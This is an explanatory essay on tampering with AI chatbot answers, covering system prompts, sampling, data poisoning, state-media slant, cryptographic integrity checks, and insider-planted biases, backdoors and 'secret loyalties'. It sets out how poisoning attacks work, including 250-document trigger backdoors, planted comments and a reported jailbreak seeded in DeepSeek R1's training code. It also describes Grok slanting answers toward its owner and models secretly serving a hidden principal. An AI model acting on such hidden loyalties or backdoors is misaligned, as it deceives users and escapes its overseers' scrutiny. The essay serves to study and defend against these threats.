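# Can the information AI systems give people be kept free of human tampering?

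## How an AI answer is made, and what counts as tampering with it

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on one or more large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People now ask chatbots questions they would once have looked up in a reference book or asked a pharmacist. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

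Very few of those people can see how their answer was made. Staff at the company, strangers who publish on the web, governments and app makers can all change it, openly or secretly. In computer security, data has *integrity* if nobody has altered it secretly or without permission. How much integrity an AI answer can have depends first on how a chatbot produces it.

Suppose someone types, "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking it with ibuprofen, a common painkiller, raises the risk of serious bleeding. The usual advice is not to combine them unless a doctor has agreed, and leaving out the word "not" can reverse that advice.

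### From the training text to the screen

Work on an AI answer starts long before anyone asks the question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers and data workers first gather text from across the internet, delete duplicates, and filter out harmful or private material. For warfarin, this text presumably includes drug leaflets, medical papers and patients' forum posts. A filter that treats talk of drugs as harmful will remove some of it. Outsiders can also affect the data by planting misleading pages where the developer is likely to collect them (data poisoning). The reader has no way to notice this, and the developer may not notice either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden sabotage of AI models, point out that poisoned examples leave no obvious trace in the finished system,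 because the model has learned a pattern and contains no suspicious line of code for a scanner to flag.

Training then turns the text into *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. An engineer with the right access could alter the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne think a developer would usually catch crude edits, because developers save snapshots during training and log the error at each one, so they would notice a sudden jump. They worry more about someone replacing the whole weights file with a model poisoned elsewhere.

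Developers then train the model on human judgements. People rate sample answers, and the training software shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they rated highly. For health questions, OpenAI has a network of more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 sample responses. Researchers turn the feedback into scoring guides, which they use to measure whether answers are accurate, clear and "appropriately cautious". Somebody's view of appropriate caution therefore affects how sternly the chatbot warns about ibuprofen. Most data of this kind is private, so interfering with it generally takes an insider, though Banerjee and Aarne mention that outsiders could try to game the thumbs-up buttons that some systems learn from. A reader might sense that an answer is timid or breezy but can't see where the tone came from.

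When a question reaches the model, it is preceded by a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the provider (the company that runs the model) or from the maker of an app. Anthropic publishes much of this text for its consumer apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared successive versions and found a new paragraph about illegal drugs. It tells Claude to give life-saving information, such as dangerous interactions, but to decline to give protocols for dosing or combinations. That rule would not affect answers about ibuprofen, but it shows that a few typed lines can change what people learn about mixing substances, without retraining the model. The published text is also incomplete. When Willison asked the model about a tool missing from the published prompt, its reply described further blocks of instructions that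 Anthropic adds depending on which features are on.

App makers can also add instructions of their own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the app maker's instructions, then the user's. It acknowledges that users may not know about the messages ranked above theirs. A pharmacy chain could tell its chatbot to recommend the house brand, and the customer would see only the recommendation. Information can also be lost without anyone tampering. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts parts of it, favouring the newest and most relevant text, and the user may not know which parts remain. If a user mentioned taking warfarin two hundred messages ago, the model may answer a question about ibuprofen without considering how the two drugs interact.

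Many systems also fetch web pages or documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model, a step called *retrieval*. Whoever writes those pages, or decides which ones the search returns, influences the answer. This is one of the few steps where readers have a fair chance of noticing that influence, if the chatbot shows its links. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a test on drug questions in Thai, Copilot cited sources ranging from Britain's National Health Service to Pantip, a Thai discussion forum, while the other two chatbots cited none.

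The model then writes its reply one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin is" the model gives "risky" 70%, "sometimes" 25% and "fine" 5%. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts these probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 100%, so lower temperatures favor the likeliest tokens and higher ones even out the odds. At T = 1 nothing changes, and one reader in twenty gets a sentence that begins by calling the combination fine. At T = 0.5 that falls to about one in 220. As T approaches zero, everyone gets "risky". The provider or the app maker picks the setting, and a reader can get a bad answer by chance without anyone tampering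 with it.

This makes real tampering harder to spot, because a difference between two people's answers is weak evidence of it. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, researchers put the same questions to chatbots two weeks apart, and the accuracy ratings matched exactly only 67.4% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be due to model updates rather than chance, since providers can update a model within two weeks. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* repeated each question three times, and Gemini sometimes refused once, twice or every time. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, set the temperature to zero and used one standard prompt throughout, but they could not verify that OpenAI had left the underlying model unchanged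 during the two weeks of their study.

Separate programs may screen the question or the reply before the user receives an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that passed flagged requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company deliberately tuned the classifiers broadly and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests; they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A pharmacology question could well be flagged. Anthropic committed to telling users whenever this happened, but nothing technical requires a provider to do so.

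Last, the text travels to the reader, often through an *intermediary*, a service that passes questions and answers along and can read or change them. The app may then shorten the reply, translate it, or hide the warning about bleeding behind a "read more" link. According to OpenAI, the model cannot determine how its messages relate to what the end user sees. The reader can't tell either without getting a copy of the original reply from the provider and comparing the two.

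### Why no answer is free of human intervention

People cannot be kept out of the process altogether. Somebody has to choose the training text, since no collection contains everything and leaving it unfiltered is also a choice. Somebody also has to judge what a good answer looks like. Without the later training, the program only continues documents, so it might follow a question about warfarin with a leaflet, a forum argument or three more questions.

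Drug interactions make a good test because they look like plain fact. Ceylan and colleagues compared GPT-5's alerts with UpToDate, a hospital reference tool that grades interactions from no known interaction to "avoid combination". GPT-5 raised 349 alerts for which UpToDate listed no interaction, and it graded 323 of those as major. It may have been wrong in most of these cases, but someone still has to decide how serious a risk must be to justify a warning. A low threshold produces so many alerts that doctors learn to ignore them, while a high one misses interactions that cause bleeding. Data alone cannot settle how to balance these risks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the general point that what "helpful and safe" means depends on context and on value-laden decisions, which would remain even with a more intelligent model.

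Because humans influence every AI answer, checking for human influence can't reveal tampering. Readers need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

### Two tests: authority and disclosure

Information security traditionally protects three properties of data: confidentiality (only the right people can see it), integrity, and availability (it is there when needed). The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *integrity*. The most common idea among them is that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since its creation, transmission or storage. Some definitions also cover accidental damage, and some count only changes that went undetected. A separate entry for *data integrity* specifies that the property covers data in storage, during processing and in transit.

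Banerjee and Aarne apply this idea to AI, defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". Their definition covers a model's weights, its training data, and the systems used to train and run it. With ordinary software, a company can compare the program it is running with the one it approved, and a match is good evidence that nobody has interfered since. But a model file can match the approved one perfectly and still contain something that a stranger planted in the training text a year earlier, so checking its integrity also requires checking how it was made.

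They also think integrity gets less attention than availability, which companies protect because outages cost money, and confidentiality, which has at least a detailed framework for protecting model weights. The essay *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* predicts that integrity will become the most important of the three.

"Secret or unauthorized" contains two tests. A change passes the authority test if someone entitled to make it approved it, and the disclosure test if the people who rely on the answer could know about it. *Tampering* is then a human change, deliberate or careless, to an AI answer or to what produces it, that fails either test. The standard definition, from NIST, is narrower. It covers only an "intentional but unauthorized act", which excludes an engineer's careless change and a company's authorized change that it knowingly hides. Someone about to take ibuprofen needs a definition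 that covers both. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also emphasizes disclosure. It calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs advance the interests of a particular actor, possibly an executive at the company that built it, and nobody has told the operators, auditors or users.

A safety filter like Anthropic's passes both tests because the company running the model chose it, announced it and promised to tell the user each time it is applied. A pharmacist with a legitimate question may find the filter far too broad, but that is a complaint about policy. If the company stopped notifying users and changed nothing else, they would get a weaker model's reply under the stronger model's name, which would be tampering on the disclosure test alone.

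If an employee rewrites the system prompt without permission, the change fails the authority test, whatever it contains. In 2025, xAI said this was how the instructions for its chatbot Grok had been altered. The test is harder to apply when the employee is more senior. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives can often override security controls and can justify unusual access as a business need. If a chief executive orders the model to favour one drug maker, it may be unclear whether the company has authorised the change. The authority test requires a rule about who may approve what, and where a company has no such rule, the judgment has to rest entirely on whether the change was disclosed.

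Suppose an AI provider sells a hidden advertisement, and a reply about back pain recommends one brand of painkiller as a result. Everyone with authority at the company has agreed to this, but the reader doesn't know about it. *Artificial Insecurity*, a blog series by the digital rights organisation Access Now, reports that OpenAI has promised to label advertisements in ChatGPT and keep them from influencing answers, but doubts that the promise will withstand pressure from advertisers. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. These statements are a limited form of disclosure, since a reader cannot check them from the chat window. The pharmacy's chatbot is a harder case, because most customers would guess that it favours the pharmacy's own brand. Still, when the product could cause bleeding, leaving customers to guess seems a poor substitute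 for telling them.

Suppose next that a law forbids chatbots to mention a certain medicine. If the test is authority, the result depends on whose authority counts, and people who reject the law will not accept the state's. Disclosure is an easier test to apply. OpenAI commits to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws, and a line saying that the law prevents a fuller answer would pass the test. If the law forbids that line too, the omission counts as tampering even though it is lawful, because the reader lacks a fact without knowing that it is missing.

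The tests are hardest to apply to the faulty update. An authorised team releases an authorised update, and the chatbot stops warning about bleeding. Nobody approved that effect, and nobody could have disclosed it before it was found. OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with its rules, and treats such cases as serious bugs. It probably makes most sense to apply the authority test to the effect as well as to the release. On that reading, the update is careless tampering from the first day, and also hidden tampering from the day the company learns of the fault and keeps quiet.

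Sometimes it is unclear whether anybody changed anything. In July 2025 users found Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If that is right, there was no edit for anyone to authorise, so the authority test does not apply. The disclosure test still does, because readers were not told that the answers they were getting were slanted towards the owner.

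Disclosure also has a weakness, because it comes in degrees. A notice beside the answer is fuller disclosure than a paragraph on a documentation page that hardly any user opens. Anthropic's partly published prompts fall somewhere in between.

### What integrity leaves open

An answer can have integrity and still be false. In the intensive care study, Ceylan and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the checker on how severe a patient's interactions were in 55 of 84 cases. Newer models may well do better, and the checker can be wrong too, but a model can make such errors without anyone interfering. Access Now considers confident error a more pressing problem for language models than outsiders altering data. An employee who secretly corrects a wrong dose makes the answer true but still destroys its integrity. That matters to readers because the same access would let someone who meant harm, or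 who knew less about drugs, change the answer too.

Integrity is also different from neutrality. Banerjee and Aarne note that people hold incompatible views of what balanced political representation would be, so developers have no agreed target. Integrity is a more modest requirement. If a company trained a model to argue for herbal remedies, told everyone it had done so, and nobody tampered with the model afterwards, the model would be biased but would still have integrity.

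Integrity is also different from secrecy, although both involve keeping intruders out. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may access and disclose information. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality but doesn't change the model's answers. If anyone can download a model's weights, they aren't secret, but anyone can still check that their copy is genuine. Secrecy can even work against people who rely on AI answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets, but says that low transparency makes AI systems harder for independent researchers to study.

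### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, supplies exact tools for one part of the problem: showing that particular data has not changed.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a very different string beginning 185f8db3. The hash is the same length whether the file contains one word or a model's weights, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A hospital can record the hash of a model it has approved and recompute it every morning to check that the file has not changed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of check to guard against swapped models. The hospital must store the recorded hash where an attacker cannot change it, or the attacker could replace both the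 model and the hash. A hospital that uses the model over the internet cannot do this check because it does not have the file.

A *commitment* binds someone to particular data before they reveal it. Suppose a provider wants to be able to show later which system prompt it had on 1 March, without publishing the prompt. It joins the prompt to a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. In June it shows an auditor the prompt and the number, and the auditor recomputes the hash and checks it against the published one. The random number stops people from guessing the hidden text. Without it, if the text could only be "safe" or "unsafe", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The provider can no longer pretend that it committed to a different prompt, but the commitment does not show that it actually ran the one it committed to.

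A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a secret key approved an exact sequence of bytes. In a toy version of RSA, one of the standard methods, the provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Say the hash of its answer about ibuprofen is 4. The provider raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the hash of the answer. If an intermediary deletes the word "not" from the answer, the hash changes, say to 5, and the check fails. Anyone can see that 33 is 3 times 11 and work out the secret number from that, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

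Signatures protect against tampering after the data is signed, but not before. A poisoned model can still have a valid signature, and a provider that inserts an advertisement into a reply will sign the advertisement along with the rest. In *attestation*, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, which moves the signing closer to the moment when the model writes the answer.

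## Shaping answers through the text a model learns from

People can change what a model learns without access to the company's computers. Publishing text can be enough, if the developer's crawler (the program that collects web pages) picks it up and the filters don't remove it. A government that fills its country's newspapers with approved articles may do this without even thinking about AI.

### How repetition becomes a tendency

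A model that predicts the next word does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation appears in its training text. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and 900 call it risky while 100 call it fine. The best prediction is then 90% "risky" and 10% "fine". If someone plants another 100 pages that call it fine, the split becomes 82% to 18%. If only ten pages discuss taking an obscure herbal remedy with warfarin, and all of them warn against it, 100 planted pages move "fine" from zero to 91%. Real models also generalize from one wording to others, and later training changes the probabilities again, but the arithmetic shows why planted text has the most effect on topics that little other text covers.

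The finished model holds no record of where a tendency came from, because training adds up billions of tiny changes to the weights. Similarly, someone who sees only the total 17 can't tell whether it came from 9 and 8 or 12 and 5. The links under a chatbot's answer don't show where the tendency came from either, because they list only the pages the chatbot retrieved.

Exact wording is a partial exception, since models can memorise text that appears often in their training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, used this to look for propaganda in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers gave the model the opening of a 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public archive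 of web pages that many developers train on, had saved that article at least 17 times. The same test found nothing from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them. The model could also have absorbed their slant without memorising any sentences, which this test would not detect.

A model can also repeat a false story without the detail that would identify its source. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, and 183 had faced legal action of some kind. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained one model on the false posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text. They trained three separate copies of each and asked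 every copy 12 questions about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson. The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the 36 answers from copies trained on the false posts, compared with 3 for the corrected posts and 1 for neutral text. It often appeared without the number 183, so a search for that figure would have missed those answers. The false posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than a rumour would normally have on the web.

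### State media in commercial models

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) looks for this kind of influence in chatbots in public use. Five of its six studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes articles for newspapers to print. The researchers had 530,694 of these scripted articles from earlier work. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

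They first checked whether this text reaches training data. CulturaX, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. Over 3.1 million of them, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with the state articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in the dataset. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the official wording had spread to other parts of the web before the crawler found it.

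Companies keep their training data secret and might have filtered such text out, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized it. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state articles, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each, and counted near-exact completions. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so the companies had very probably trained on the text. Neither study shows that this training changed any opinion the models express.

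The third study is the only one that changed the training text and measured the result, so it provides the only direct causal evidence of how state text affects a model. The team used a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 extra documents of one type: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then trained every copy in the same way, in English, to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with the original model's on 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, and judged which were more favourable to the government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had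 no effect. The original model described China as an autocratic country, while the copy trained on the full set of scripted news described it as a democracy.

Training on ordinary web pages also made the model's answers more favorable to the government, though less so than training on the scripted news, so some of the shift comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the most recent training text influences a model most, and these copies were trained on the state articles last, with no other text mixed in. Waight and colleagues present this as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

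If state text has this effect in commercial models, they should favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China and 52.8% of the others, which is close to chance. With AI judges and a different set of questions, the figure for China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, higher than for smaller models from the same companies. The fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Party, and again the answers in Chinese were more favourable. Because the researchers controlled the language,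 these two studies show that it changes the answer, but they can't show that state media is the reason. People writing in Chinese might think better of their government, or companies might train their models differently in the two languages.

The sixth study is purely correlational. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, and compares answers in that language and in English to 4,941 questions, about 134 per country. The lower a country stood in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, the more the answers in its own language favoured its rulers. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so answers in those languages aren't simply more favourable in general. But countries without a free press differ from others in many other ways, including how much their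 citizens dare to write online. That fear also results from state control, but it removes criticism from online text rather than adding praise.

The models in the paper were already old when it appeared, so the team reran the studies on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that the findings held. The audit of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, covered 38 countries. These results answer the objection that only retired models have the problem, but the same team used the same method, so any flaw in it would carry over. There is good evidence that state text can slant a model's answers and that commercial models give slanted answers. The first most likely explains the second, but that will remain an inference until a company lets someone test it on its real training data.

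### What 250 documents can do

Waight's team needed thousands of articles, but a much smaller number, 250, has become famous. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

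Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed *share* of the training text, which would make bigger models safer. If the attacker instead needs a fixed *number* of documents, attacking a bigger model takes no more of them, while the web offers more and more places to put them.

The models learned to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, rather than to hold a false belief. They wrote normally without the phrase. This is a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a cue. People with access to the training itself can put in more elaborate ones. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the training text, so all the evidence about what follows it came from the attacker. A false claim about warfarin or Xi Jinping, by contrast, would be mixed with everything else the model has read on the subject. By the arithmetic above, 250 planted pages would outweigh 10 accurate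 ones but have almost no effect against a million.

Souly and colleagues also leave open whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and whether more complex behaviour requires more documents. In a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. DFRLab overstates these findings in its investigation when it says that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers and that only a full retrain repairs the damage.

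In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put models of up to 4 billion parameters through the whole training process. They found that behaviour the models learned from planted web text, and showed when given a cue, could survive later training on clean data. It survived more strongly in larger models.

### When the planted text makes a claim

Preferences seem to survive less well than cued behaviour. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated how comments posted by an outsider under other people's web pages might enter training data, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of sampled pages had comment sections. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of a page into plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Together, these rates give an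 attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Someone who wanted to get 250 documents in would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which would be hard by hand but manageable with a program.

They then trained models on text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text amounting to 0.1% of the total raised the preference for the favoured name from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary training in following instructions, only 2.6 points of that 19-point shift remained. A smaller share of the shift survived in bigger models, the reverse of what Hu's team found for backdoors. A likely reason is that later training includes many ordinary questions and answers that pull a lopsided preference back towards the middle, but none that contain a backdoor's secret cue.

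The Chinese slant in Waight's experiment survived later training, but those models had been trained on thousands of state articles in a row immediately before it. How much of a planted opinion reaches a real chatbot probably depends on how much planted text there is, when in training it appears, and how much other text competes with it. Nobody outside the companies can measure that for a commercial model.

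In medicine, even a small effect may be enough to hurt someone. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, reports their conclusion that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that false text made up 0.001% of the training data and that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when the researchers used prompts designed to draw them out. Scores on standard language tests did not change, so a hospital that chose its model by those scores would have had no warning.

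Asking the model directly about a suspect fact is a better check, but it can overstate or understate how much a false fact affects the model's decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each of several capitals, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. In a direct comparison, the models ranked the false capital above the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers. False picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over models that had learned the true capitals in the same way. When trained on half as many false statements, two small models still ranked the true capital first in nearly half the cases, but a good part of the decisions that switched from the true city to the false one came from those cases. So a chatbot might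 correctly state that two drugs interact and still suggest a treatment plan that combines them.

### Governments as suppliers of training text

There is no evidence that governments set out to influence AI models in the period Waight's team studied. They already controlled the press for other reasons before developers began crawling the web for training data. State outlets can afford to give their articles away, while independent newspapers increasingly charge for access, and some are suing to keep their work out of training data. A developer who takes whatever is free will therefore get a growing share of official text without anyone planning it.

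Some governments now seem to be planning to shape AI answers through the text models learn from. DFRLab counted 37 articles from the English-language site of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl in November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly meant to shape AI answers. It is unknown whether these articles have changed any model's weights, since Llama 3.1 finished training before most of them existed.

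China is taking a more official route through its National Data Administration, which published the *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) as a draft in April and in final form in June. The plan treats data as a bottleneck for Chinese AI, particularly for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content, against 49% for English, so the plan has an obvious economic motive. Others also see a political motive. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, links the plan to social control. Globes, an Israeli newspaper, cites a New York Times report that China wants to supply the world's developers with free datasets that match its values.

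Data about factory robots is unlikely to change what a chatbot says about Taiwan. Free, clean, well-labelled Chinese text about history and law would be more likely to, because developers are short of such text and there would be little other Chinese text to offset its influence.

### Filters, source records and reference checks

Developers already filter their training text, mostly for quality. Those filters remove most planted comments, but they remove ordinary comments at about the same rate, because they score how well a page reads, not its purpose. Graf's team also tested rewriting, in which a developer has a model rephrase pages before training on them. This removed gibberish and strange repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning, as one would expect of a good paraphrase.

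DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and removing known propaganda sites before training. This takes few resources and is worth doing, but in the Chinese case, blocking every known government and news site would have caught only 12% of the documents that matched state articles. Matching the wording, as Waight's team did, finds many more but requires a collection of the state's articles to compare against. Removing those matches would also delete up to a quarter of the dataset's material on some Chinese leaders, and filtering can't add the criticism that censors kept people from publishing.

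Developers could also record the address, collection date and hash of every document, and publish a commitment to the full list so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had altered it. If a planted site came to light, developers could use these records to identify immediately which models had learned from it. Graf and colleagues propose using such information during filtering as well. Developers could treat readers' comments separately from the main article, give less weight to pages where anybody can post without logging in, and compare snapshots of a page to see what someone has added since the last visit.

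But a record of where a crawler found a document doesn't show who wrote it. A scripted article on a commercial newspaper's site would be recorded under the newspaper's address. Outsiders also need to be able to read the records. Waight's team could count state articles in CulturaX because the dataset is public, but could only infer their presence in OpenAI's and Anthropic's data. Attackers can study published data and filters too. For a reader who wants assurance, that risk seems worth taking, because only the company can check a secret training set.

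A third kind of defence checks the model's answers rather than its training text. Alber's team compared model output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. In a batch with 50 harmful passages, it would find 46 and raise about 11 false alarms. Where harmful passages are rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. The method works whether the error was planted or accidental, and it's probably the most useful protection for a question like the one about ibuprofen. But it depends on a database that people have good reason to trust, and no such database exists for questions like whether a country is an autocracy.

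Teaching a model the truth afterwards doesn't reliably undo the effects of false training. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the correct capitals, the models gave the right answers again, but the decisions that depended on those answers did not recover.

### Is lawful publishing tampering at all?

One can argue that a Beijing newspaper that prints an official article has not tampered with anything. It has broken no Chinese law and has not accessed OpenAI's computers. Publishers have authority over their own pages, and the developer chose to collect them. Companies, churches and campaigners also publish in bulk to persuade people, and nobody calls that tampering with readers' minds. Useful information spreads the same way. Waight and colleagues examined the vaccine schedules of more than 59 countries and found signs that public health agencies influence models too. A definition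 of tampering that included all of this would also include the work of every diligent Wikipedia editor.

The opposite answer starts from the person reading the chatbot's reply. Someone who picks up a party newspaper knows whose views it contains. When a model trained on that newspaper repeats its wording, the reader sees a neutral-sounding answer with no source, an effect that Waight's team compares to laundering. The reader relies on the answer and can't know what shaped it, so it fails the disclosure test, whether or not the law allows it.

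Even when a publisher discloses who paid for its articles, people who get the same claims from a chatbot may not find out. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website with Israeli government funding, published more than 100 AI-written articles in under a month, apparently for chatbots to find. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reports that the site names the advertising firms involved and the Israeli state agency behind them. One article, Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), is also on file in the US Justice Department's register of foreign agents, which anyone can search.

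It seems best to judge the publisher and the developer separately. A publisher that hides who wrote a text, for example by running a state script as ordinary news in a commercial newspaper, conceals something that matters to everyone who later uses the text, and it is fair to call that tampering. A publisher that signs its work has not tampered, even if it hopes that models will be trained on it. The duty to disclose then falls on the developer, who chose to train on the text and is the only one who can tell users about it. Since 2026, developers have had published evidence that their models describe some governments more favorably in those governments' own languages. A developer that confirms this in its own tests and doesn't tell users is hiding a known slant from them.

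## Hidden aims put into a model by people with access to its training

Someone who can only publish text has to hope that a crawler collects it, that the filters keep it and that later training doesn't undo its effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". A person with access to the training has a much better chance of success, because they can study the filters first, put examples straight into the private data used in later training, and test the finished model to see whether it changed as intended.

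Many people have this access or could get it. Junior researchers and engineers work on training runs every day, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. Intruders can steal an employee's login, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit the employee. Contractors who train a model for someone else, or supply its data, have access by agreement. Executives can order a change. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because states have the money and the motive, and rate insiders as moderately likely. They cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which software in diesel cars cut emissions when it detected a test, as a warning about company leaders.

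Most of the evidence about attacks from inside comes from models that researchers have tampered with themselves. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator carried out a real attack without inside access, by putting text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past R1's safety rules.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

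A general bias is always active. Suppose somebody trains a chatbot to play down the risk of bleeding, and this changes one in five of its answers about blood thinners. An auditor who asks 30 such questions has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one changed answer. Banerjee and Aarne therefore think bias is the easiest of these aims to detect, although it is harder to remove than to find.

A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the chatbot plays down bleeding only when the question contains a certain product code, which occurs in one question in ten million. An auditor who tries 10,000 ordinary questions has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the behaviour.

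*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that in a standard backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response during training. A secret loyalty can leave much more to the model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes two scales. Activation ranges from a narrow trigger to the model continually judging whether the situation calls for action, and behavior ranges from a single preset action to whatever the model thinks will help its *principal*, the person or group it serves. At the narrow end of both scales, a secret loyalty is much like a backdoor that benefits the principal. At the broad end, a chatbot loyal to a drug maker might recommend the company's painkiller to a patient and play down a bad trial result to a journalist, without anyone having planned either reply. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 weren't yet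 capable of the broad kind but might be soon.

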